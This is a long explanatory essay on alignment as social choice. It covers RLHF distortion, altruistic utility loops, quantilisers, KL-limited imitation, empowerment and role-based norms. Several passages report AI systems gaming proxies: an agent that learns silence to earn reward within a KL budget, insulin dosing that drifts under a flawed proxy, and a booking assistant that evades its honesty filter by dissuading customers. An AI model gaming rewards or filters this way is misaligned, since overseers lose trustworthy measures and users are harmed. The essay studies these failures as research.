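At β = 1 this is 42%, and the reward model correctly prefers y. At β = 20 it is 53%, and the reward model prefers x. The switch comes at about β = 16. When people choose inconsistently, those who care little choose almost at random, so their choices carry little weight. As people become more consistent, each choice gets closer to a plain vote and depends less on how much the person cares, so more reliable annotators can produce a worse result.

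*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. If everyone in the example has a utility of 0 for their less preferred answer, the average utility is 0.4 for y and 0.06 for x, so choosing x has a distortion of about 6.7.

They prove that some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. When utilities lie between 0 and 1 and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

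(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 10 at β = 20. Their proof relies on a small minority with a strong preference. At β = 20, suppose about 9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 91% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Every answer then wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special answer is about ten times as good on average, but no amount of data of this kind can identify it.

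A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it doesn't need a reward model. When majority preferences form a cycle, as they do for Ana, Ben and Chloe, it spreads its choices over several answers. RLHF has a higher worst-case distortion. Without a KL limit, that distortion is at most the square of the formula above and, for large β, at least about β.

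With a KL limit, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with β. This happens when most training comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model then learns how other answers compare with that one but ranks them incorrectly against each other, and the KL limit forces the trained model to choose among them.

This worst case may have little bearing on ordinary training. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF with a cap on rewards is nearly optimal when the training comparisons come from the same distribution as the starting model's answers. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the earlier one had left open the case where the distributions match. The reply makes RLHF look much safer on average,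 but an outcome that is nearly optimal on average can still be bad for a small group.

Asking each person for more information helps, as Sen's argument would suggest. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons from each person instead of one are enough to work out which types of preference exist in the population. A developer could then optimise the Nash product or any other rule. How long someone takes to choose may also show how much they care.

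Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect disagreement without collecting new data. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using the low end of each predicted range as the score reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

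Sometimes a system can avoid the conflict by giving different people different answers. If half of the users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other half value them the other way round, any single answer gives an average of 0.5, but a personalised system can give everyone 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible distortion limit to every group on a chosen list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, its method's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Personalisation works for coffee or conversation, but not for Ana and Ben's fund, because they have to share whatever it builds.

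### Choosing the trade-off openly

For such shared decisions, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose learning each person's preferences separately and then letting the designer choose a rule for combining them. They describe each option by measurable features and assume a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. A model's impact is the amount of each feature it adds, averaged over all its decisions, compared with choosing at random.

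Suppose choosing the clinic over the park adds 2 units of health and removes 2 units of leisure. Ana values a unit of health at 3 and a unit of leisure at 1, while Ben values them at 1 and 2. If this is the only kind of decision, their gains and losses compared with a coin toss are:

| How often the model chooses the clinic | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
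| 100% | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Each person's gain is a weighted sum of the model's impacts on health and leisure. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Finding the largest total gain is then a standard linear optimisation problem, even with a condition such as "nobody may lose more than 0.5", which halves the total in the example. When the model makes many kinds of decision, it can often make up for Ben's loss on one by favouring him on another that matters more to him.

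The method also shows that if an RLHF model meets the same decisions in use as in training, its average effect on each person's welfare is the same as if it settled each decision by copying a randomly chosen annotator's choice. This is consistent with the Borda count result, which matters most when further training pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answer. Here the model chooses between two given options with the probabilities it has learned.

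Copying a random person can be much better than following the majority. In the 60/40 example, if everyone chooses consistently, random copying gives an average utility of 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.20, compared with 0.06 for always choosing x. It also gives nobody a reason to lie, because a person's answer matters only when the model copies it. But its distortion has no upper limit, since a few people may care enormously about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes.

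Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. In the language model data, from 2,387 annotators, maximising the total, using RLHF and copying a random person each left some people worse off than under random choice. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare lowered the average, and a higher minimum lowered it further. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of people. Copying a random person lost only a limited share of the best possible total in all four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people differed mainly in how much they cared rather than in which option they favoured, so the worst case did not arise.

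These are calculations from past choices, and nobody has yet shown that a deployed model would produce the same welfare. The guarantees hold only if the features capture what people care about. The researchers reduced language model answers to 15 features and don't claim this is enough in practice. The method also requires knowing which decisions the model will face. Because it again treats consistency as strength of preference, a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much.

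The designer still has to set the weights and the minimum levels. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that RLHF already sets weights implicitly, through the choice of who labels the data. Their method makes the weights explicit so that people can argue about them, but they leave open who should set them.

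## What if people's utilities depend on one another's?

The rules for combining utilities start from a separate number for each person. But people often care how others fare, so Ana's utility may depend on Ben's while his depends on hers. These linked utilities usually have a consistent solution if people's concern for each other isn't too strong. Adding up the solved utilities is harder to defend, because it gives extra weight to whoever the others care about most and can put generous people at a disadvantage.

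### Solving for two people

Let s₁ be Ana's private satisfaction, meaning what she gets from an outcome apart from any concern for Ben, and let s₂ be his. If she gives his utility a weight of a, and he gives hers a weight of b, then

u₁ = s₁ + a·u₂ and u₂ = s₂ + b·u₁.

Substituting the formula for u₂ into the formula for u₁ gives u₁ = s₁ + a·s₂ + ab·u₁, so

u₁ = (s₁ + a·s₂)/(1 − ab).

In the same way, u₂ = (s₂ + b·s₁)/(1 − ab). Suppose an outcome gives Ana a private satisfaction of 2 and Ben 4, and both weights are 0.5. Their utilities are then 5.33 and 6.67. We can also reach these numbers in steps. If each counted only the other's private satisfaction, Ana would have 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 and Ben would have 5. But Ana is also glad that Ben has 5 instead of 4, which raises her utility to 4.5, and his rises to 6 for the same reason. Each later round adds less. The economist Theodore Bergstrom posed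 a puzzle of this kind in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, in which Romeo and Juliet love both spaghetti and each other.

People who care about each other can still disagree. Simon, Saari and Keller show in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (2020) that two people who give some weight to their own private satisfaction have identical utilities only if their private satisfactions are always equal. Suppose the clinic gives Ana a private satisfaction of 1 and Ben 0, and the park does the reverse. If each person's utility is their private satisfaction plus half of the other's utility, Ana's utility is 1.33 for the clinic and 0.67 for the park, and Ben's is the other way round.

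A weight of 0.5 has no meaning until both utilities have a unit. If the assistant doubles Ben's numbers, it must also halve a and double b to describe the same two people. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, object that such models depend on numbers nobody can observe, since two sets of numbers that rank Ben's options identically can give Ana different preferences. They use only rankings, and define an altruist as someone who follows her own "core" preferences whenever the other person shares them. But their model covers only one person's concern for another, so it doesn't deal with loops.

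### When the feedback is too strong

The equations have no unique solution when ab = 1. If both weights are 1, the equations can hold only if s₁ + s₂ = 0. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, take an example from the economist David Pearce in which both private satisfactions are 1. Each person's utility would then have to be 1 higher than the other's, which is impossible. If the private satisfactions are 2 and −2 instead, the equations require only that Ana's utility be 2 higher than Ben's, so there are infinitely many solutions, such as 2 and 0 or 102 and 100.

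Now suppose Ana and Ben each want only what the other wants. Both private satisfactions are 0, and the equations reduce to u₁ = u₂. The assistant could assign both of them a utility of 10 for the clinic and 0 for the park, or the reverse, and either assignment would satisfy the equation. If good means satisfying their utility functions, then good is undefined here, however well the assistant knows them.

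When the weights are positive and ab is greater than 1, the formula gives an answer again, but with the signs reversed. With weights of 2 and private satisfactions of 2 and 4, the utilities are −3.33 and −2.67. Adding 1 to Ana's private satisfaction lowers her utility by a third of a point and Ben's by two thirds, so an assistant that trusted the formula would try to raise their utilities by reducing their private satisfactions. Pearce, quoted by Ray and Vohra, explains that no plausible process of adjustment leads to these utilities. If Ana's private satisfaction falls by 1, her utility at first falls by 1, Ben's then falls by 2, hers falls by another 4, and the falls keep growing.

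If each person's concern isn't proportional to the other's utility, the equations can also have more than one solution. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both utilities could be 0 or both could be 1. Two people who love each other might therefore both be happy or both be unhappy in otherwise identical circumstances.

### Larger groups

For a larger group, let u be the list of everyone's utilities and s the list of their private satisfactions. Let A be a table of weights, in which row i and column j hold the weight that person i gives to person j's utility, with zeros on the diagonal. Then

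u = s + Au, so u = (I − A)⁻¹s,

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Bergstrom's *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) uses the theory of matrices with a "dominant diagonal" to study when such a system gives each person a unique utility function. If no weights are negative, the condition is that the weights each person gives to all the others add up to less than 1 in some choice of units. Simon and colleagues describe the condition as requiring every principal minor of I − A to be positive. A principal minor is the determinant calculated from only one subgroup's rows and columns. For two people it is 1 − ab. The determinant for the whole group can be positive even when a subgroup's is negative. For example, if two couples ignore each other and the weights within each couple are 2, the determinant for all four people is (−3) × (−3)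 = 9, although the signs are reversed for both couples.

The condition is very strict for large groups. If everyone gives everyone else the same weight, a weight of 0.01 is too high in a town of 101 people, because the hundred weights add up to 1. With eight billion people, the limit is about one in eight billion. Simon and colleagues expect few problems in practice, because analysts usually scale a person's weights to add up to 1, including the weight on her own satisfaction. But then the equations are solvable partly because of how analysts scale the weights, and not only because of what people want.

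### Counting the same interest twice

Adding the two solved utilities gives

u₁ + u₂ = [(1 + b)·s₁ + (1 + a)·s₂]/(1 − ab).

Ana's private satisfaction therefore counts for more if Ben cares about her, which is the double counting that Ng objected to. If she is selfish and he gives her utility a weight of 0.5, the sum of their utilities is 1.5s₁ + s₂. Suppose the clinic gives Ana a private satisfaction of 1 and Ben nothing, while the park gives Ben 1.4 and Ana nothing. The clinic has the higher sum, 1.5 to 1.4, although Ben prefers the park by 1.4 to 0.5 even with his concern for Ana included. If he hadn't cared about her, the assistant would have built the park.

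If we scale each person's weights to add up to 1, as in the example of Sally and Bob, the imbalance grows and Ana's private interest counts twice as much as Ben's.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, worries that this punishes altruists. He imagines five siblings who each give the others' utilities a weight of 0.1, except Primus, who gives them 0.2. Once we solve the equations, each of the other siblings gives Primus's private satisfaction a weight of 0.16 and any other sibling's 0.18. In the sum of all five utilities, Primus's private satisfaction has a weight of 1.77 and each of the others' has 1.94. Demski concludes that the "utility monster" is the perfectly selfish person, whom everyone helps and who does nothing in return.

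A reader replied that this is the right result. Primus gets part of what he wants whenever someone helps his siblings, so a helper trying to satisfy everyone has less reason to serve his private interests. The reader accepted that this could create bad incentives, but thought those incentives should affect people's strategy, not the definition of their utility. Demski sees the sum more as a coalition that people choose to join, and wants its terms to reward those who decide to care about others.

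Ben, for example, has an incentive to pretend not to care about Ana, because the assistant would then build the park and his true utility would rise from 0.5 to 1.4. The reader's reply is therefore less convincing if the assistant has to ask people what they want, or if the sum is meant to be a fair agreement.

### Counting only private satisfaction

The decision analysts Bell and Keeney would let people's altruism extend only to each other's private satisfaction, to avoid double counting and an endless chain of comparisons. Simon and colleagues answer that solving the equations directly avoids the endless chain. This shows that consistent utilities exist, but Ana's interests still get extra weight when the assistant adds the utilities up.

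Demski suggests a similar restriction, in which Ana's utility would be s₁ + a·s₂. This has a solution for any weights, and Primus's siblings would no longer care less about him than about each other. But the double counting remains, because in the sum, Ana's and Ben's private satisfactions still have weights in the ratio 1 + b to 1 + a, and Primus's has a weight of 1.4, while each of his siblings' has 1.5. The restriction also ignores part of what people want. The same reader objected that caring about someone's preferences includes caring about the people they care about. Demski agreed, and said he didn't know how to balance this against his worry about incentives.

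To remove the double counting, the assistant has to ignore people's concern for each other and maximise s₁ + s₂. Nobody could then lose influence by being generous, but the assistant may choose something nobody wants, as the hedonistic helper did when Sally and Bob both preferred that Sally have all the pleasure. This conflict isn't inevitable, because Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, gives conditions under which a measure that combines people's preferences with their interests ranks policies the same way as the Pareto principle.

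The assistant would also need to separate private satisfaction from everything else a person wants. Dziewulski and Woźny's definition of core preferences suggests watching what Ana chooses when Ben is indifferent between the options. In a large group, however, few choices may matter to only one person.

### Malice

The weights can also be negative. If Ana and Ben dislike each other and both weights are −0.5, private satisfactions of 2 and 4 give utilities of 0 and 4. The sum of utilities gives less weight to people whom others dislike. Suppose three people each give Chloe's utility a weight of −0.5, and all other weights are zero. Her private satisfaction has a weight of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 in the total, so the assistant could raise the total by making her worse off.

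Counting only private satisfaction would protect Chloe, but it would ignore people's love for one another as well as their hatred. Ignoring only the negative weights would keep the love, but this requires a judgement about whether malicious preferences should count. The Pareto principle doesn't help either. If someone wants the exact reverse of whatever Chloe wants, no change can please them both, so the principle never ranks one option above another and the choice depends entirely on the weights.

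Ray and Vohra consider groups in which people affect each other only through their utilities, and the equations for those utilities have a unique, stable solution for the group and for every subgroup. They prove that if each person in such a group is doing the best she can for herself, given what the others do, no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. This holds for love, hate or any mixture of the two. Mutual hatred therefore needn't lead to waste, though the outcome could still be cruel. Ray and Vohra don't claim that such situations are common.

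### Preferences that refer to themselves

Loops can also arise within one person. The philosopher Ben Bradley discusses people who want their own lives to go badly, which creates a paradox if a good life means getting what you want. In an example from Skow's *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (2009), a man's ordinary desires contribute −6 to his welfare, and he also has a desire of strength 10 to be badly off. If that desire is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, so he is not badly off and the desire isn't satisfied. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied.

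Skow's solution is to let desires be partly satisfied. Suppose welfare runs from −20 to 20, and the desire to be badly off goes steadily from fully satisfied at −20 to fully frustrated at 20. The man's welfare W must then equal −6 − 10W/20, so W is −4 and the desire is satisfied to degree 0.2. This works only if the degree of satisfaction changes continuously, so Skow has to deny that anyone can have a desire that switches from satisfied to unsatisfied at exactly zero welfare.

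The same paradox can involve two people. Suppose A's only desire is that B be well off, and B's only desire is that A be badly off. This leads to a contradiction if desires must be either fully satisfied or not satisfied at all, but if they can be partly satisfied, both people can have a welfare of zero. Allowing partial satisfaction still doesn't settle how well off someone is if their only desire is to be well off. They could consistently be well off or badly off, much like the couple who each want only what the other wants.

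Philip Trammell describes a city of "Saints", each of whom adopts the city's overall ranking of outcomes as their own. Because the overall ranking is meant to be derived from the individual rankings, nothing determines it. Suppose the city averages its residents' utilities, and one ordinary person with utility u joins 99 Saints. The average W must satisfy W = (u + 99W)/100, so W = u, and the newcomer's preferences alone determine the city's ranking. The Saints don't object, but this is the most extreme version of Demski's worry.

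Carlsmith accepts that there are many such problems and has no general solution. He replies that they come from self-reference and aren't special to preference theories. The sentence "this sentence is false" causes similar trouble for truth, and a theory that counts true beliefs as part of welfare would have the same problem if someone believed "this belief is false". This fairly answers the charge that preference theories are uniquely incoherent, but an assistant can't use it to decide what to do for the Saints. A coin toss would probably do no harm there, since none of them has a private interest in the result.

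## Can a helper do without a full measure of others' utility?

A helper can do a lot without a full measure of people's utility, but it still needs some proxy for what is good for them. It could optimise a rough score less aggressively and stay close to behaviour people already trust, give people more options and let them choose, or follow rules that suit its role. Each approach avoids some of the work of inferring, scaling and adding up utilities, but depends on a new proxy that can fail in its own way.

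### Picking from the top few per cent

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser as an alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans a careful official might propose, weighted by how likely she is to propose them. It ranks these plans by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the official. As q approaches zero, it comes to pick the highest-scoring plan she might ever propose.

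A quantiliser can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. Expected harm can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/q, even if the proxy leaves that harm out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, gives the limit as 10 times the original expected harm for the top 10% of actions and 100 times for the top 1%. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the official's plans would bankrupt the fund. With q = 0.01, the probability of bankruptcy is at most 0.1. A maximiser would be certain to bankrupt the fund if one of those plans had the highest score. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

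The best q depends on facts the designer may not have. In the earlier example, true values have a standard deviation of 1 and a fault adds 10 points to the score of one option in a thousand. The average true value of the chosen option is about 1.7 with q = 0.1 and 2.4 with q = 0.01. With q = 0.001 it is close to zero, because the top thousandth consists almost entirely of faulty options. A designer who didn't know how common the fault was couldn't tell which of these settings to use.

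The limit on harm also assumes that the proxy overlooks only costs. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) extends the theory to proxies that also overlook benefits. Suppose 99% of the official's plans have an unmeasured benefit of 1, and the 1% with the highest scores have an unmeasured cost of 99. The plans look harmless on average, but a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would always choose a very harmful one. Carey proves that the guarantee is useful only if unmeasured benefits have an upper limit. If unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee. This is a serious restriction for an assistant whose plans could affect a whole town for decades.

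Carey tested quantilisers in three simple video games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a jumping robot was supposed to travel forwards but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so an agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat the maximiser in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the jumping game and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory's guarantee applied. A small q also leaves less to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

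MIRI also acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, which is a problem for long tasks. If the agent picks from the top 1% at every step, a harm that requires two unusual steps in a row can become 10,000 times as likely. If it picks from the top 1% of whole sequences instead, the original 100-fold limit holds but the agent gains little. With normally distributed scores, the top 1% of options for a single decision average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 1% of sequences of 100 independent decisions average only about 0.27 per decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm that is not much harder to compute than ordinary optimisation.

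### Imitating people who can be trusted

A quantiliser is only as safe as its trusted distribution. In practice, developers have only a model that has learned to predict what the official would do, not her true distribution of plans. The KL penalty in RLHF also relies on a learned approximation, because it keeps a language model close to a starting model that imitates human writing.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this substitution can remove most of the protection. Suppose the official would never forge a signature, but the model's training data don't show her in a similar situation. The data then don't rule out forgery, so the model might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could then forge signatures 10% of the time while staying within its limit.

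The theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and favours simple ones. When something unprecedented happens, the predictor has to allow for people switching to some simple new behaviour. Pursuing maximum reward is simple to describe, so an agent could wait for such an event and then start maximising reward while adding little KL divergence. More training data helps little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

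Nobody can build the idealised predictor, but Cohen and colleagues found a similar weakness in a real language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The agent used most of its budget at the start, because after that the starting model also predicted silence. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the starting model's conversations better 89% of the time.

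With a KL budget of 10, the agent was less consistently silent, but the judge still preferred the starting model 85% of the time. An agent that always does what a model does once in about 22,000 conversations has a KL divergence of roughly 10 from that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. The agent had therefore stayed close to the model of human behaviour while moving much further from actual humans. The experiment supports the part of the theory about simple behaviours, but silence earned a high reward because of the particular score used, not because high-reward behaviour is simple in general.

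The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives the official a 0.6 probability of choosing the clinic and 0.4 of choosing the park, and another gives the reverse. The imitator gives each option 0.4 and uses the remaining 0.2 to ask her for help. If any model gives forgery zero probability, so does the imitator. As long as the true model is in the set, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the official herself.

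This approach requires somebody to be available to answer questions, though the theory implies that requests eventually become rare. Cohen and colleagues also concede that the restriction could prevent an agent from making full use of superhuman abilities. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. A collection of neural networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the collection might omit the model that matters.

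### Limiting where actions lead

Even a perfect model of trusted behaviour may not help if the limit on departing from it applies to each action separately, because small changes in an agent's actions can add up to a large change in the outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al.) describes a simulated system that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the system learns to give slightly less each time. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

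They therefore limit how far the agent changes the distribution of situations it reaches. Let r be the correlation between proxy and target under a trusted base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the situations the new policy reaches and those the base policy reaches. If gains over the base policy are in standard deviations, then

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · (gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

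Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the target must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the formula guarantees only that the target won't fall by more than 0.25 standard deviations. A designer could use this to decide whether a new policy is safe to adopt, but would need a reliable estimate of r, which requires measuring the target under the base policy.

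The table gives results from two of their simulations, in which a score closer to zero is better.

| Training method | Insulin, thousands | Pandemic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 | −12.3 |
| Proxy with no limit | −599.0 | −29.6 |
| Proxy with the best limit on actions | −73.4 | −12.2 |
| Proxy with the best limit on situations | −47.6 | −10.2 |
| True target | −43.4 | −2.7 |

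A limit on situations achieved about 86% of the possible improvement for insulin but only about 21% for pandemic policy, so the improvement lost to caution varies a great deal. Both figures are favourable because they come from the limit strength that gave the best result on the true target. For a chatbot that answers a single question, limiting actions and limiting situations are equivalent, so the distinction matters mainly for agents that act over many steps.

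### Distrusting unfamiliar scores

A blanket limit restricts every departure from normal behaviour equally, even where the score is accurate. An alternative is to lower the score only where it is likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this in *From Curiosity to Caution* by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. This network predicts badly when an answer is unfamiliar, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward.

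A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. When the reward model alone chose the answer, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512. In one case, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000.

The penalty uses familiarity as a proxy for reliability. It helped even on a very different set of reasoning problems, where the reward model's accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Adding the penalty raised final accuracy to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1%. The penalty could also count against a correct answer that takes an unusual approach, which is the kind of answer people might want a capable helper to find.

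The penalty needs careful adjustment too. Networks that predicted the reward model's activity more accurately improved the choice of answers less, because they also predicted it well on unfamiliar answers. Yu and colleagues could see this because they knew which answers were correct. A developer who can't check the target lacks that information when adjusting the penalty.

Another way to find doubtful scores is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. If three models score an answer 9, 8 and 2, a cautious helper would use the 2. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduced overoptimisation. They worked better when the models differed from the start of training rather than only in the final stage. But some exploits survived because every model made the same mistake. If people's comparisons favour long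 answers, for example, all the models may learn to overrate length, and checking for disagreement will not reveal the error.

All these methods give up some benefit for safety. Marklund and colleagues point out that constraining an agent's capabilities limits the value it can produce. A helper that stays close to what people already do might improve how a clinic runs, but it is less likely to discover a treatment that nobody would have tried.

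### Giving people more options

A helper could also stop trying to work out what Ana wants and make it easier for her to get whatever that is. Researchers formalise this idea as empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions control what happens next. It is

E = max I(A; S),

where A is her action, S is the state that results, and I is their mutual information in bits. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If Ana stands in a hall with four unlocked doors to different rooms, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If three doors are locked and she has to leave, it is zero. It is also zero if all the doors are open but she ends up in a random room whichever one she picks, because variety without control doesn't count.

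Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, gave an assistant the goal of increasing a person's empowerment. In simple simulations, this could help where goal inference failed, for instance because the person's real goal was not among those the assistant considered. Computing empowerment exactly is slow, so they used a quicker estimate based on how widely the outcomes of random actions vary. The resulting assistant helped people steer a simulated lunar lander. However, the estimate is a proxy for empowerment, which is itself a proxy for what people want. A craft that could crash in many different places would also score highly on the estimate, because its outcomes would vary widely.

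*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works in more complicated environments. It learns a compact representation of how a person's actions affect later states, then rewards the assistant for strengthening that effect. The method did better than earlier ones in simulated tests and also worked in a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game.

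Empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes, whether or not anyone cares about the difference. Letting Ana choose among eight colours of park bench would give her 3 bits, but a choice between the clinic and the park would give her only 1. A designer could count only the differences that matter to Ana, but would then have to find out which ones do.

People also sometimes want fewer options. Alice gave up a choice when she asked her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to ignore that request. It might also discourage a woman from choosing to become a nurse, since that would close off her career as a violinist. Options are valuable partly because people can choose one and give up others, and a measure of how many options remain leaves this out.

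Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a broader measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of possible goals, and allow for people's limited rationality and the social norms they follow. Their measure combines everyone's long-term power and gives extra weight to avoiding inequality and risk. The AI system maximises it only "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often without always taking the best one. They cautiously suggest this may be safer than pursuing a utility-based goal directly.

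This avoids inferring which goals people actually have, but the designer must still decide which possible goals to include and how much each counts. Combining people's power also requires a common scale and a view about inequality, which brings back much of the difficulty of adding up utilities. The system also needs a good model of the world, because it has to predict what people could achieve in circumstances that may never arise.

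Because power is often scarce, whose power to increase matters as much as how to measure it. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) tests assistants in small simulated worlds with more than one person. Assistants that maximised one person's empowerment could greatly reduce another's influence and reward. For example, a robot could clear Ana's path by pushing boxes into Ben's. Maximising joint empowerment reduced this problem, but it also reduced the reward of the person the assistant was meant to serve. Ana and Ben would face the same conflict over the fund, since giving one full control would leave the other with none.

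### Following the norms of a role

People often trust helpers without expecting them to maximise anything. A good accountant keeps honest books and a good nurse respects a patient's refusal, and both follow standards that come with the job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose designing AI systems the same way. A system with a narrow task would follow standards for that task, and a general assistant would aim to be what people broadly agree a good assistant should be. Everyone affected would help negotiate these standards.

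They think inferring a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another. In other settings, they argue, preferences change too much with time and context to serve as a target. They also reject the idea of one powerful system that serves humanity's combined preferences. They would rather have many systems that do different jobs under different norms, so that people with conflicting aims can each get help within limits they all accept.

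Norms like those for a trustee might suit the assistant that manages Ana and Ben's fund. It would have to consult both of them, publish its reasons, refuse bribes and not try to change what they want. The last rule would forbid it from converting Bob to conspiracy theories, even if his new preferences gave the highest total utility. Ana and Ben might agree on these norms and still disagree about whether to build a clinic or a park.

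*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the proposal to the institutions that build and use AI. A system can follow its operator's wishes perfectly and still do harm if the operator is pursuing a bad proxy. In the paper's example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score for the recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Improving the recommender alone won't help much if the company still judges it by engagement.

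One proposal is for AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which record what people care about, why, and how those concerns fit together. A thick model should distinguish lasting values from addictions and passing fashions. It should also represent shared commitments, such as trust within a community, and apply the reasons behind a value to new situations. For example, an assistant asked for health advice might find out that the user wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life.

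Some companies already guide their models with principles written in plain language. Edelman and colleagues think this is too loose, because such text doesn't specify what a value is or how one value supports another. For example, a moderation system with a vague rule against slurs might ban members of a minority who are reclaiming a word. Thick models would restrict what counts as a value, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence, without prescribing which values people should hold.

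One objection is that norms bring back the problems they are meant to avoid. Somebody has to specify what "respect a refusal" means, measure whether the system does it, and combine the views of people who disagree about it. Deciding that compulsive scrolling is an addiction and not a value also takes a judgement similar to the one Harsanyi made when he excluded spurious preferences. If developers train a system on a score for following norms, the system can learn to exploit that score. For example, the booking assistant satisfied its filter without becoming honest when it stopped lying and began talking customers out of their trips.

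One reply is that preference-based methods already rely on such judgements. Edelman and colleagues point out that a designer could ask people to make infinitely many comparisons, so choosing among them requires some theory of what matters. To find out whether Ana values integrity, for example, a designer has to know that questions about keeping promises under pressure are relevant. Making the theory explicit at least lets people argue with it. When two groups disagree about free speech, they can discuss a record of their reasons.

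A better reply, in my view, would be that many norms don't have to be maximised.

An assistant that refuses a bribe has fully complied with a rule against taking bribes, so it has less reason to exploit errors in the measure than if it were maximizing a score that can always go higher. People can also agree on limits without first agreeing on a common scale for their utilities. But the advantage is smaller for norms that come in degrees, such as being helpful or fair, and a system under pressure to achieve something else will still look for gaps in the rules.

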